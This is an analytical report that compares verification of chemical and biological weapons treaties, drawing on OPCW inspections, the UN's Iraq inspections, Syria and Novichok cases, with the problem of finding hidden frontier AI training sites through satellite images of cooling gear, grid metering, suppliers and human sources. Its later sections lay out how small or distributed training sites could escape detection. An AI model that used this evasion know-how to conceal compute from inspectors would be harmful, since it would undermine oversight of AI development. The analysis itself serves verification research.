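Other chemical production facilities are the weakest point among the declared sites. This category contains almost 90 percent of all inspectable sites, and some of its plants regularly switch between products, which would make it easier for them to switch to a chemical warfare agent. But a plant in this category has only about a 3 percent chance of being inspected in a given year. If sites were selected purely at random, its chance of at least one inspection in ten years would be about 27 percent.

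The visits are also less thorough. They last a day instead of four, and the inspectors can read the company's records only if the host government agrees that this would help. The company gets five days' notice. In 2024 the OPCW used an average of about eight inspector-days (inspectors multiplied by days) per visit, compared with 18 per Schedule 2 inspection.

Biological production methods are also making the category harder to apply. The treaty counts chemicals that a plant makes "by synthesis", and its drafters had ordinary chemical reactions in mind. Companies now make some of the same products with living cells or enzymes, and in 2024 member states were still discussing how the inspection rules should treat these processes.

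More money would solve much of this. Visiting each of the other facilities once a decade would take about 444 inspections a year, just over three times the number in 2024. States would also have to relax the limit on visits per country, which would probably be harder than finding the money because some of the most powerful members benefit from the limit.

### Weapons outside the declarations

Inspection failed in a different way in Syria. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. In March 2017, attackers used sarin at the town of Ltamenah. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) draws the obvious conclusion that the government had either kept some undeclared sarin or started making it again. OPCW members ordered Syria to declare where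 it had made and stored the weapons, and suspended its voting rights in 2021 when it did not.

The inspectors' questions led Syria to amend its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites, six warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. This shows that careful checking can reveal gaps in a declaration, because a false account of one site may conflict with documents or samples from another. But the inspectors depended on the government they were investigating. In 2018 they found a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, a military research site they were allowed to enter, and six years later Syria had still not explained it well enough for them to close the case.

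Progress became much faster after President Bashar al-Assad fell. In May 2026, with the new authorities' help, OPCW teams visited undeclared sites in northern and central Syria, where they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and collected thousands of pages of documents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria destroyed 42 bombs that August, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). It destroyed the first missile in November, according to Shatta's report for Syria's state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

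The OPCW pays for its Syrian mission mainly with voluntary contributions, and it withdrew its staff for several weeks in the spring of 2026 because of threats in the region. According to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026), the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret in the 1970s and 1980s, exposed a second gap. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russian military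 intelligence officers, and Russia denied involvement.

No Novichok was on the schedules at the time. Having one as a weapon was still illegal, because the ban depends on the holder's purpose. But industry inspectors mainly look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, so a routine visit might have missed a Novichok even in a declared plant. Member states added several Novichoks to Schedule 1 in June 2020, but a determined chemist can still look for an agent outside the list. In August 2020, somebody poisoned Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW found an agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

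### The inspection nobody has requested

The treaty's drafters knew that states might hide weapons at undeclared sites, so they created the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper, this is a much stronger power than anything in the BWC.

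No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and governments have several plausible reasons for holding back. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. The host can delay access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, and the evidence may be gone by then. If the inspectors find nothing, they would seem to clear the accused. The accuser may then face a challenge inspection in return.

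States have preferred to ask for help on their own territory. In 2024 Ukraine invited the OPCW to investigate a suspected chemical attack near the front line. Two laboratories separately found CS, a riot control tear gas that the CWC forbids as a method of warfare, in a grenade shell and soil from a trench. Britain had also asked for technical help after the Salisbury attack. Such visits can identify the chemical an attacker used, but they happen at the victim's invitation, so they do not get inspectors into the suspect's laboratory.

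The challenge inspection may still deter some violations, because a government hiding a weapons plant cannot rule out a demand to inspect it. But it did not deter Syria, and the threat has probably weakened because nobody has carried it out in almost 30 years.

### What "more inspectable" means

The CWC's shortcomings at declared sites come mostly from a lack of resources and the limits states agreed to. States could pay for more visits to ordinary chemical plants, allow longer ones and open more records. None of that would have uncovered the Syrian bombs, which were at undeclared sites and were found only after a new government took power.

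*OPCW inspection guidance*, from Britain's DESNZ, says that inspections build confidence in each state's compliance and are meant to deter violations. The regime does this reasonably well. The OPCW knows where most of the relevant industry is and what it makes, and a government that wants to use a declared plant for weapons knows that inspectors may visit, which is the kind of deterrent the BWC protocol's defenders wanted.

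Chemistry is easier to inspect than biology in this limited sense. An AI agreement that worked equally well would give inspectors regular access to declared data centers, but states would still depend largely on their own intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones.

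## How small can a hidden chemical or biological weapons plant be?

A government's chance of hiding a weapons plant depends on how large the plant is, what equipment it needs and how quickly a civilian factory can turn into one. Much of the public evidence comes from UN inspectors who worked in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study for the US Congress.

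### Tonnes and kilograms

The study compares the two kinds of programme roughly as follows.

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity that matters militarily | Hundreds of tons for a substantial arsenal | As little as a few kilograms |
| Cost of a large arsenal (1993 dollars) | Tens of millions | Possibly under 10 million |
| Scale of the plant | Industrial | Can be as small as a laboratory |
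| Special equipment | Some, but a careless government can omit much of it | Almost all of it also has civilian uses |
| Time to switch from civilian work | Weeks or months | Short at some sites, with no general figure |

Iraq's biological programme was likewise much smaller than its chemical one. Iraq said it had made about 3,850 tonnes of its three main chemical agents, according to figures the United Nations published in April 1995. Its main chemical complex, which posed as a pesticide business, covered 100 square kilometres and took three years to get from concept to production, according to *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program*. At 109 sites, UNMOVIC (2005), the UN's second inspectorate for Iraq, counted about 4,780 monitored dual-use chemical items and 130 biological ones.

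A few kilograms is enough only if the attacker can spread the agent efficiently. A government that wants to fill bombs will probably make far more. Iraq eventually declared 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents.

Finished chemical agent is easier to hide than the plant that made it. A hundred tons of nerve agent, enough for many conflicts, would fit into a dozen trailer-trucks, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 chapter *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation*. Outsiders are therefore most likely to notice a chemical weapons programme while the government is building and running the plant.

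### What outsiders can notice

A Libyan plant at Rabta was conspicuous. In the 1980s American satellites tracked its construction in the hills south-west of Tripoli, where 1,300 labourers from Thailand worked under tight security. Libya called it a pharmaceutical factory, but it had high fences, 40-foot banks of sand and an oversized air-filtration system. In 1988 a toxic spill killed a pack of wild dogs nearby, and American intelligence reportedly overheard Libyan officials phoning the plant's German designers for help.

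The Office of Technology Assessment took this account from the press without vouching for it, but Libya confirmed the basic suspicion in 2004, when it joined the CWC and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. Libya was also unusually easy to watch, because it relied on foreign workers and suppliers who could talk and because it had few other chemical plants to hide this one among.

Safety equipment is a less reliable sign of a weapons plant than Rabta's filters suggest. A government that accepts injuries can do without much of it. Iraq's chemical weapons workers had about 100 accidents a year, ten of them major. The German government once argued that a plant sold to Iraq by a German company was unsuitable for chemical weapons because it lacked adequate safety equipment. According to the study, the equipment was missing because Saddam Hussein tolerated the casualties. Stricter environmental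 laws have also led ordinary chemical companies to install the filters and corrosion-resistant pipes that once looked suspicious.

A biological plant gives outsiders even less to notice. In the 1970s American analysts suspected the Soviet site at Sverdlovsk because satellite pictures showed tall incinerator stacks, cold stores, animal pens and double barbed-wire fences. They were right, but a vaccine maker may need most of these things too. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation* suggests looking for heavy security around a supposed brewery or sugar refinery, or for large numbers of laboratory animals where nobody is making vaccines. It describes such evidence from overhead pictures as nearly always ambiguous.

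Converting a civilian plant can leave even fewer signs. A multipurpose chemical plant that makes certain pesticides or flame retardants could switch to nerve agents within weeks or months. The OPCW inspects most such plants so rarely that an owner would have plenty of time to switch over and back between inspections.

Iraq needed only a few months to convert a biological site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, on the edge of Baghdad, and made a biological agent there before the year ended. To convert the plant, it suspended vaccine production and put up several brick walls. At Al Fudaliyah, an agricultural research centre, it made no significant changes, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005). UN inspectors visited Al Dawrah repeatedly from 1991 and recognized that it could make biological agents,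 but judged it legitimate because they saw no change to its original design. They learned that Iraq had made an agent there only when Iraq told them in August 1995.

### Al Hakam's cover story

Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, had about twenty large buildings spread over roughly three by six kilometres of desert, according to the United Nations (1996). Iraq built it in secret between March and December 1988, without foreign contractors, because contractors had exposed the purpose of its chemical complex. Foreign suppliers could not get export licences for the large fermentation equipment Iraq wanted, so Iraq moved in vessels from a veterinary laboratory and a protein plant.

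Western intelligence agencies did not identify Al Hakam before the Gulf War, and the coalition did not bomb it. The coalition did bomb a baby milk factory that it suspected of biological weapons work.

In May 1991 Iraq declared Al Hakam as a civilian site, and later said the plant was for making single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes. Iraq cleaned the site before UN inspectors first arrived that September, and their samples contained no biological warfare agents. But the inspectors noticed air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-like buildings set far apart and a weak commercial case for the products. The fermenters were also too small for commercial feed production. Richard Spertzel, who led the UN's biological inspectors, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that feed producers did not use tanks of 2,000 or 5,000 litres, and that most dismissed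 anything under 100,000 litres.

The inspectors wrongly assumed that nobody would grow dangerous germs at the plant because it had very little containment, the barriers that keep germs away from workers and the surroundings. According to CBW Events, one internal inspection report concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons, which infuriated some members of the inspection team. The German government had made the same mistake about the chemical plant.

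Iraq's purchases discredited its cover story. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media, which are nutrients for growing bacteria, supposedly for hospital tests. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the media would have lasted them almost two centuries, but they were guaranteed for only four to five years. They also arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally receive packages of a kilogram or less.

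The inspectors could account for only 22 of the 39 tonnes. Iraq claimed that the remaining 17 had gone to provincial hospitals and been lost in riots after the war. It supplied delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents at Al Hakam. Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the programme, defected the following month. Iraq then admitted that it had filled weapons with the agents and had used two other sites, Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah. Iraqi workers blew up Al Hakam under UN supervision in 1996. Several sources later told the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that biopesticide work at Al Hakam after 1991 was a cover for keeping the equipment.

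The inspectors thus took almost four years to expose a plant that Iraq had already declared, even with their exceptional powers. By the spring of 1995 they had 16 cameras at the site. Much of what they learned about the wider weapons programmes came from elsewhere, including foreign suppliers and bank records, according to the United Nations (2006). In 1992 one team found a diagram of a construction company's completed projects on the wall of its director's office. Several of the projects belonged to the weapons programmes.

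The import records were decisive partly because Iraq had bought so much. A programme to make a few kilograms of agent would need far less growth medium, and its purchases might look like those of an ordinary laboratory.

### Why most suspicious sites are innocent

One response is to inspect every site above a certain size, but for biology the threshold would have to be very low. FAS reports that the UN inspectors in Iraq concluded that breweries and even university microbiology laboratories could make biological agents, so they had to monitor these too. By April 1995 they were monitoring about 80 biological sites, though the agency behind the weapons programme had used five. Shortly before the 2003 invasion, UN teams were still visiting food companies, a university biology department and a tuberculosis centre, according to UN News' *UN germ warfare experts probe food-processing facilities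 in Iraq*.

Foreign intelligence did little to narrow the search. Governments gave the UN a list of suspected biological sites, but according to UNMOVIC, none of the sites that inspectors visited because of it had been part of the programme. The list did not include Al Hakam, Al Dawrah or Al Fudaliyah.

Chemical inspectors could narrow their search much further than biological inspectors could. They surveyed 57 Iraqi sites in 1994, and by April 1995 only two of the sites they monitored could make banned items. Bombing and UN demolition had already destroyed most of the chemical weapons plants, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference.

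Suppose a country has one secret biological weapons site among its civilian sites. Inspectors visit every site above a chosen fermenter capacity. A visit raises suspicion 90 percent of the time at a weapons site and 5 percent of the time at an innocent one. All these numbers are invented.

| Smallest fermenter capacity covered | Innocent sites visited | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the weapons site |
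|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 litres | 40 | 2 | 31% |
| 1,000 litres | 400 | 20 | 4% |
| 100 litres | 4,000 | 200 | 0.4% |

The last column assumes that the weapons site is large enough for the rule to cover. If its capacity is only 500 litres, the first two rules don't cover it. The third does, but it also flags about 200 innocent sites. Applying the third rule would require 4,000 visits in this one country, about 20 years' work at the OPCW's current worldwide rate of industry inspections.

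The visits are no less accurate at the lowest threshold, but the number of innocent sites creates what statisticians call the base-rate problem. When violations are very rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real discoveries.

A second kind of evidence helps, as the import records did at Al Hakam. Suppose the inspectors also check purchases at every flagged site, with the same error rates as the visits but independent errors. About ten innocent sites would remain under suspicion, and the chance that a site still flagged is the weapons site would rise to about 7 percent. A third independent check would raise it to about 59 percent. But the weapons site stays on the list only if all three checks flag it, so the chance that it escapes would rise from 10 percent with one check to 27 percent with three. A government with a good cover story could also defeat several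 checks at once.

A lower threshold would also give chemical inspectors more sites to check, but a military programme needs so much agent that they can set a higher one and leave out most small laboratories. This works less well against terrorists, who need much less agent.

### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had both a chemical and a biological programme in the early 1990s. It built a chemical weapons plant, Satyan 7, in a large building disguised as a shrine to the Hindu god Shiva. Prosecutors said the cult planned to make about 70 tonnes of sarin, but the plant never came close to that. The sarin the cult released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which killed at least 12 people, came from a smaller laboratory.

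The cult's biological programme failed more completely than its chemical one. Members tried to spread anthrax from an office building and from trucks, but their strain was harmless and their sprayers kept clogging, according to OODA Loop. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that this failure has received far less attention than the sarin attacks, although there are very few other cases for judging the danger of biological terrorism.

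*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with insiders to examine the cult's difficulties with chemical and biological weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists. He said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Such tacit skill comes from practice and is hard to write down.

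A biological plant can be much smaller than a chemical one, but it is not necessarily easier to run. The agent must also be turned into a weapon. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, fitting biological agents to missiles and cluster bombs poses complex engineering problems, though the United States had solved them by the 1960s. The office did not consider crude attacks on large areas technically difficult. Aum's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a government with experienced microbiologists could do.

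Inspectors can learn more from the work of turning an agent into a weapon than from the size of a plant. A Soviet institute at Oblensk reportedly had a steel chamber, about 50 feet on each side, where staff exposed tethered animals to airborne germs. A similar chamber in a supposed vaccine plant would be extremely suspicious. Analysts disagreed in 1993 about whether a state could hide a serious testing programme indoors.

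### Smaller equipment, more civilian sites

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that small continuous fermenters were replacing large tanks in advanced countries, which made it harder to tell a laboratory from a factory. The trend has continued, and by 2025–26 many drug and vaccine companies were growing cells in single-use bioreactors, which are sterile plastic bags supported by a rigid frame. They are faster to install than fixed steel tanks and need less pipework and cleaning equipment.

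Some chemical companies have also replaced large tanks with flow reactors, which pass ingredients continuously through narrow tubes or channels. These could shrink the most recognizable part of a chemical weapons plant. But making hundreds of tonnes of product would still require at least as much raw material, along with storage, transport and waste disposal, so a chemical weapons plant would keep more of its outward signs than a biological one.

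The number of legitimate biological sites has also grown. The 1993 study described it as somewhat reassuring that biotechnology was at an early stage and that few sites in developing countries had a legitimate reason to handle dangerous germs. Biotechnology is now a large global industry, and since the COVID-19 pandemic more governments have wanted their own vaccine plants. Inspectors would therefore need a lower size threshold than in 1993, and more civilian sites would exceed it.

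## How small can a hidden frontier AI project be?

The size of a hidden AI project depends on how much computation the developer wants and how long it is willing to wait. The number of chips follows from one division:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds)

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years, or about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds. An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the usual number format, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

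| Share of peak speed | H100s needed | Power, including cooling | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16,000 | 26 MW | 4,000 m² |
| 80% | 20,000 | 32 MW | 5,000 m² |
| 40% | 40,000 | 64 MW | 10,000 m² |

The middle row matches Parshall's (2026) estimate in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. He assumes the chips run at only 40 percent of peak speed, but with less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. His site would use as much electricity as 26,000 American homes but would fit on a football pitch. The other rows are based on his ratios of about 1.6 kilowatts and a quarter of a square metre per chip.

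A training run of 10^27 FLOP is about as large as any known today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, lists the run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The New York Times has since put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

A two-year run may not be worth starting, because chips and methods keep improving and a run started later can finish sooner. Parshall calculates the longest run worth starting, in years, as one divided by the combined yearly growth rate of hardware, methods and spending. At today's rates, that is about four and a half months. He expects a strict agreement to slow growth in all three, which would raise the limit to about two years. To finish 10^27 FLOP in four and a half months at 40 percent of peak speed, a developer would need about 213,000 H100s. That is slightly more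 than the capacity of Google's data center in Omaha, which Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts at 199,000 H100-equivalents.

But many frontier models take far less than 10^27 FLOP to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 FLOP each. These included models that advanced the frontier. A run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would need 6.4 MW and about 4,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed.

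*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. The worry is reasonable, but a hidden developer would also need training methods as good as Anthropic's, and McCandlish's figure covers single training runs, not the experiments before them.

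The smallest project inspectors have to find also depends on where an agreement sets its limit on training compute. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specific limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the lowest limit, 40 H100s running for two years would be enough to break the rules.

### Cooling equipment as the visible sign

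Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat, which the owner must remove from the building. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, think cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings in satellite images. They examined sites of four sizes, using a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip. The table assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

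| H100-equivalents | Power | What analysts can see from above | What they can learn from electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large data center | A load that few other customers match |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a fairly small building | A large steady load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have them too |
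| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which hospitals and hotels also have | A load like that of a hospital or a cold store |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning on something the size of a 12-metre container | A load like that of millions of American businesses |

The change between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents comes from cooling. The cooling towers that large data centers use make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and an array of towers next to such a small building is unusual. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

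Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to locate the boundary precisely, and they warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public literature describes. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the program's false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal when searching a whole country.

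Data centers above 10 MW are few enough that an inspectorate could conceivably visit every one. Researchers estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though they probably missed some in China and some that companies run for their own use. The same researchers estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers were above 0.1 MW. This larger group would present the same difficulty as breweries and university laboratories did in Iraq.

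Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI usually starts with news reports, permits or company documents. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI then estimates a site's power use from the size of its cooling units and the number and diameter of their fans. The estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed, according to TechSpot.

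Epoch AI used these methods to search only for large sites, and the ones it located hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It acknowledged in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that its list is missing many data centers below 100 MW. A government could search much more thoroughly, but the public evidence for detection at 10 MW comes from a small test, and nobody has published a search of a whole country for sites that small.

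Deliberate hiding makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They estimate that on the order of a million chips have no known owner, which sets a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden.

### People, suppliers and permits

Import records and a defector, not photographs, exposed Iraq's biological programme. AI projects leave similar traces. Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a data center needs many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could point to an undeclared site. They also suggest that analysts look for construction projects in news reports and social media posts, and that inspectors visit suspect sites. They concede that a well-hidden site with strict security would be hard to find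 with these methods.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews could add confidence that no secret project exists. They think governments could have such methods ready in less than a year. An engineer can also explain what a project is for, which is an advantage over satellite images. But human sources also become less useful as a site shrinks, because a small site employs fewer people, buys less equipment and attracts less attention from neighbours and local officials.

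Other kinds of intelligence help less with the search. The heavy data traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, so an agency monitoring outside connections would pick up only a weak signal. Instruments can detect the vibration and noise of cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion.

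They conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as an agreement's limit falls. Inspectors at a declared site can check each chip however small the limit is, and governments can track new chips from the few factories that make them. But a smaller hidden site gives off fewer signs, and more ordinary buildings resemble it.

### One training run in many buildings

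So far this section has assumed that the hidden project occupies one building. Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Each group of chips processes part of a batch of text and calculates adjustments to the model's weights. The chips then combine their adjustments so that they all continue with the same version of the model. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. With slow connections between them, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

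Distributed training reduces the need for sites to communicate. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site independently trains its own full copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange their accumulated changes, merge them and continue training. One site can fall behind or fail without stopping the others.

The method works at modest scale. Researchers used the version in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this took 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronized training, and the model matched the quality of one trained in a single data center. That model is small by current standards, and Parshall notes that nobody knows the exact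 extra cost of training a frontier model this way.

Some distributed runs would be very easy to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which a company might attempt because no single place could supply that much electricity. Each site would be enormous. Inspectors have more reason to worry about a run split among hundreds of sites, each too small for satellites to detect reliably.

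Researchers disagree about how soon distributed training could make frontier projects undetectable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale and growing about twentyfold a year, but judges its developers unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. That forecast is less reassuring about a government that already owns the chips than about volunteers who pool their computers.

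### What electricity meters can reveal

Parshall, of the Canary Institute, asked whether utilities could find small training sites on the American electricity grid. He started with sites of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Sixteen chips and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26. An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so such a site would stand out clearly on a household meter.

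Electricity reaches a neighbourhood through a feeder, a local line from a substation. A feeder typically carries about 6 megawatts on three wires, and a 26-kilowatt site accounts for roughly 1 percent of the peak load on one wire. Parshall compared the jump in load when such a site switches on with measurements from the campus of the California Institute of Technology. Ordinary equipment there caused larger jumps during the day, of 30 to 53 kilowatts, but at night a 26-kilowatt jump would have been seven to eight times the background noise.

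A utility with meters at several points on a line can detect a hidden load more easily by subtracting the electricity that reached known customers from the electricity that entered the line. The remainder is either loss or unreported use. On the campus data, this removed enough of the background for a 26-kilowatt jump to stand out even during the day.

The daily pattern of electricity use can also help identify a training site, which runs around the clock. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is only about half their peak. Parshall looked at a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, and only six usually averaged more than 90 percent of their peak. He concludes that a utility could almost always identify a 16-chip site that had its own meter.

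Utilities have already done something similar. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates there were some 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as his 16 chips. The utility, BC Hydro, compared feeder readings with customers' meter readings and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This is the best real evidence that the method works, but BC Hydro wanted to catch the growers, whereas the utility in an arms-control agreement might belong to the government under suspicion.

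A training site is harder to find when it shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that the extra load would be noticeable unless the business used at least five times as much electricity as the training site. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 chips in this way. Inspectors could not tell from meter readings alone which of them had the chips, so they would have to visit a random selection.

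A run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would need about 131 sites of 16 chips each. If inspectors visit about 5,300 of the 235,000 candidates over two years, or 2.26 percent, the chance that they miss all 131 is 0.9774^131, or about 5 percent. The table gives his results for three sizes of run, each for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site. The last column gives his worst case for the inspectors, in which small sites can be hidden at much larger businesses.

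| Training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections per year | Inspections per year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. Every site also adds people who might talk. Parshall estimates that each needs a technician's visit about once a year, in addition to the electricians and internet providers who set it up. Using fewer, larger sites doesn't help the developer, because larger sites draw more power and are harder to hide. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW, and he estimates that fewer than a thousand places in the United States could absorb that much unnoticed. Only about fifty could hide a single site big enough for 10^27 FLOP, and most of those are refineries, steel mills and other well-documented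 plants.

A limit on memory would also help inspectors. Each site must hold a complete copy of the model, and the draft treaty would limit an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its chips, so developers would have to train a smaller model for longer to reach the same performance. By Parshall's calculation, this raises the number of 16-chip sites needed from 131 to 298 for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and from 1,313 to almost 34,000 for 10^27.

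Parshall considers most of these numbers manageable because the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. But they look much larger beside international inspections. His figure of 2,649 visits for a run of 10^26 FLOP, all in one country, is about 13 times the number of industry inspections the OPCW carried out worldwide in 2025.

The calculation also depends on favourable assumptions. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meters, which he calls the domestic case, and that they recognise a training site whenever they visit one. If they recognised it on only half their visits, they would need about twice as many. He also assumes that each site has a 1-gigabit connection, that the developer uses H100s, and that inspectors can legally see customers' electricity data. Newer chips can do the same work with less power, as little as about 15 kilowatts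 for a site of this size.

Most importantly, he leaves out off-grid electricity. Scher and Thiergart think a state may be able to generate substantial power secretly. The study is therefore strong evidence that a government could find a private company's hidden sites on its own territory, but much weaker evidence that foreign inspectors could find sites hidden by a government.

### Compared with chemical and biological plants

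A hidden run of 10^27 FLOP at one site resembles a chemical weapons programme, because it needs an industrial building whose cooling and electricity use outsiders have a good chance of noticing. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over two years would fit in a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period would need only about 400 chips and 640 kilowatts, which makes it more like a biological laboratory among many innocent ones. The work could also be divided among sites as inconspicuous as a laboratory, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than a hundred of them, while a biological weapons programme may need only one. The hidden chips would also have to keep running for up to two years, while Iraq converted a vaccine plant and made a biological agent there within months. Inspectors would therefore have more sites to find, and more time to find one,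 than if they were looking for a biological weapons programme, provided the agreement's limit does not fall too far.

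## What can be counted: seed cultures, precursor chemicals, chips or model weights?

A hidden plant needs supplies, and inspectors may find the supplier easier to watch than the plant. If they know how much of a vital ingredient a country made or imported, they can ask where all of it went, including any that went to a site they don't know about. This works only if nobody can easily make more of the ingredient in secret.

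### A balance sheet for chemicals

Material accountancy means checking that the amount of material that entered a process equals the sum of what came out, what remains in stock and what was lost. For example, the insecticide plant that makes 500 tonnes a year might use 0.55 tonnes of a precursor for each tonne of insecticide. All the figures are invented.

| Entry for the year | Tonnes of precursor |
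|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 20 |
| Purchases | + 300 |
| Used to make 500 tonnes of insecticide | − 275 |
| Recorded waste | − 9 |
| Stock on 31 December | − 30 |
| Unexplained remainder | 6 |

An inspector would ask about the six-tonne discrepancy. If the plant's scales and meters are accurate to about 1 percent, measurement errors could explain roughly three tonnes of it. The rest may have leaked, or somebody may have taken it to another building.

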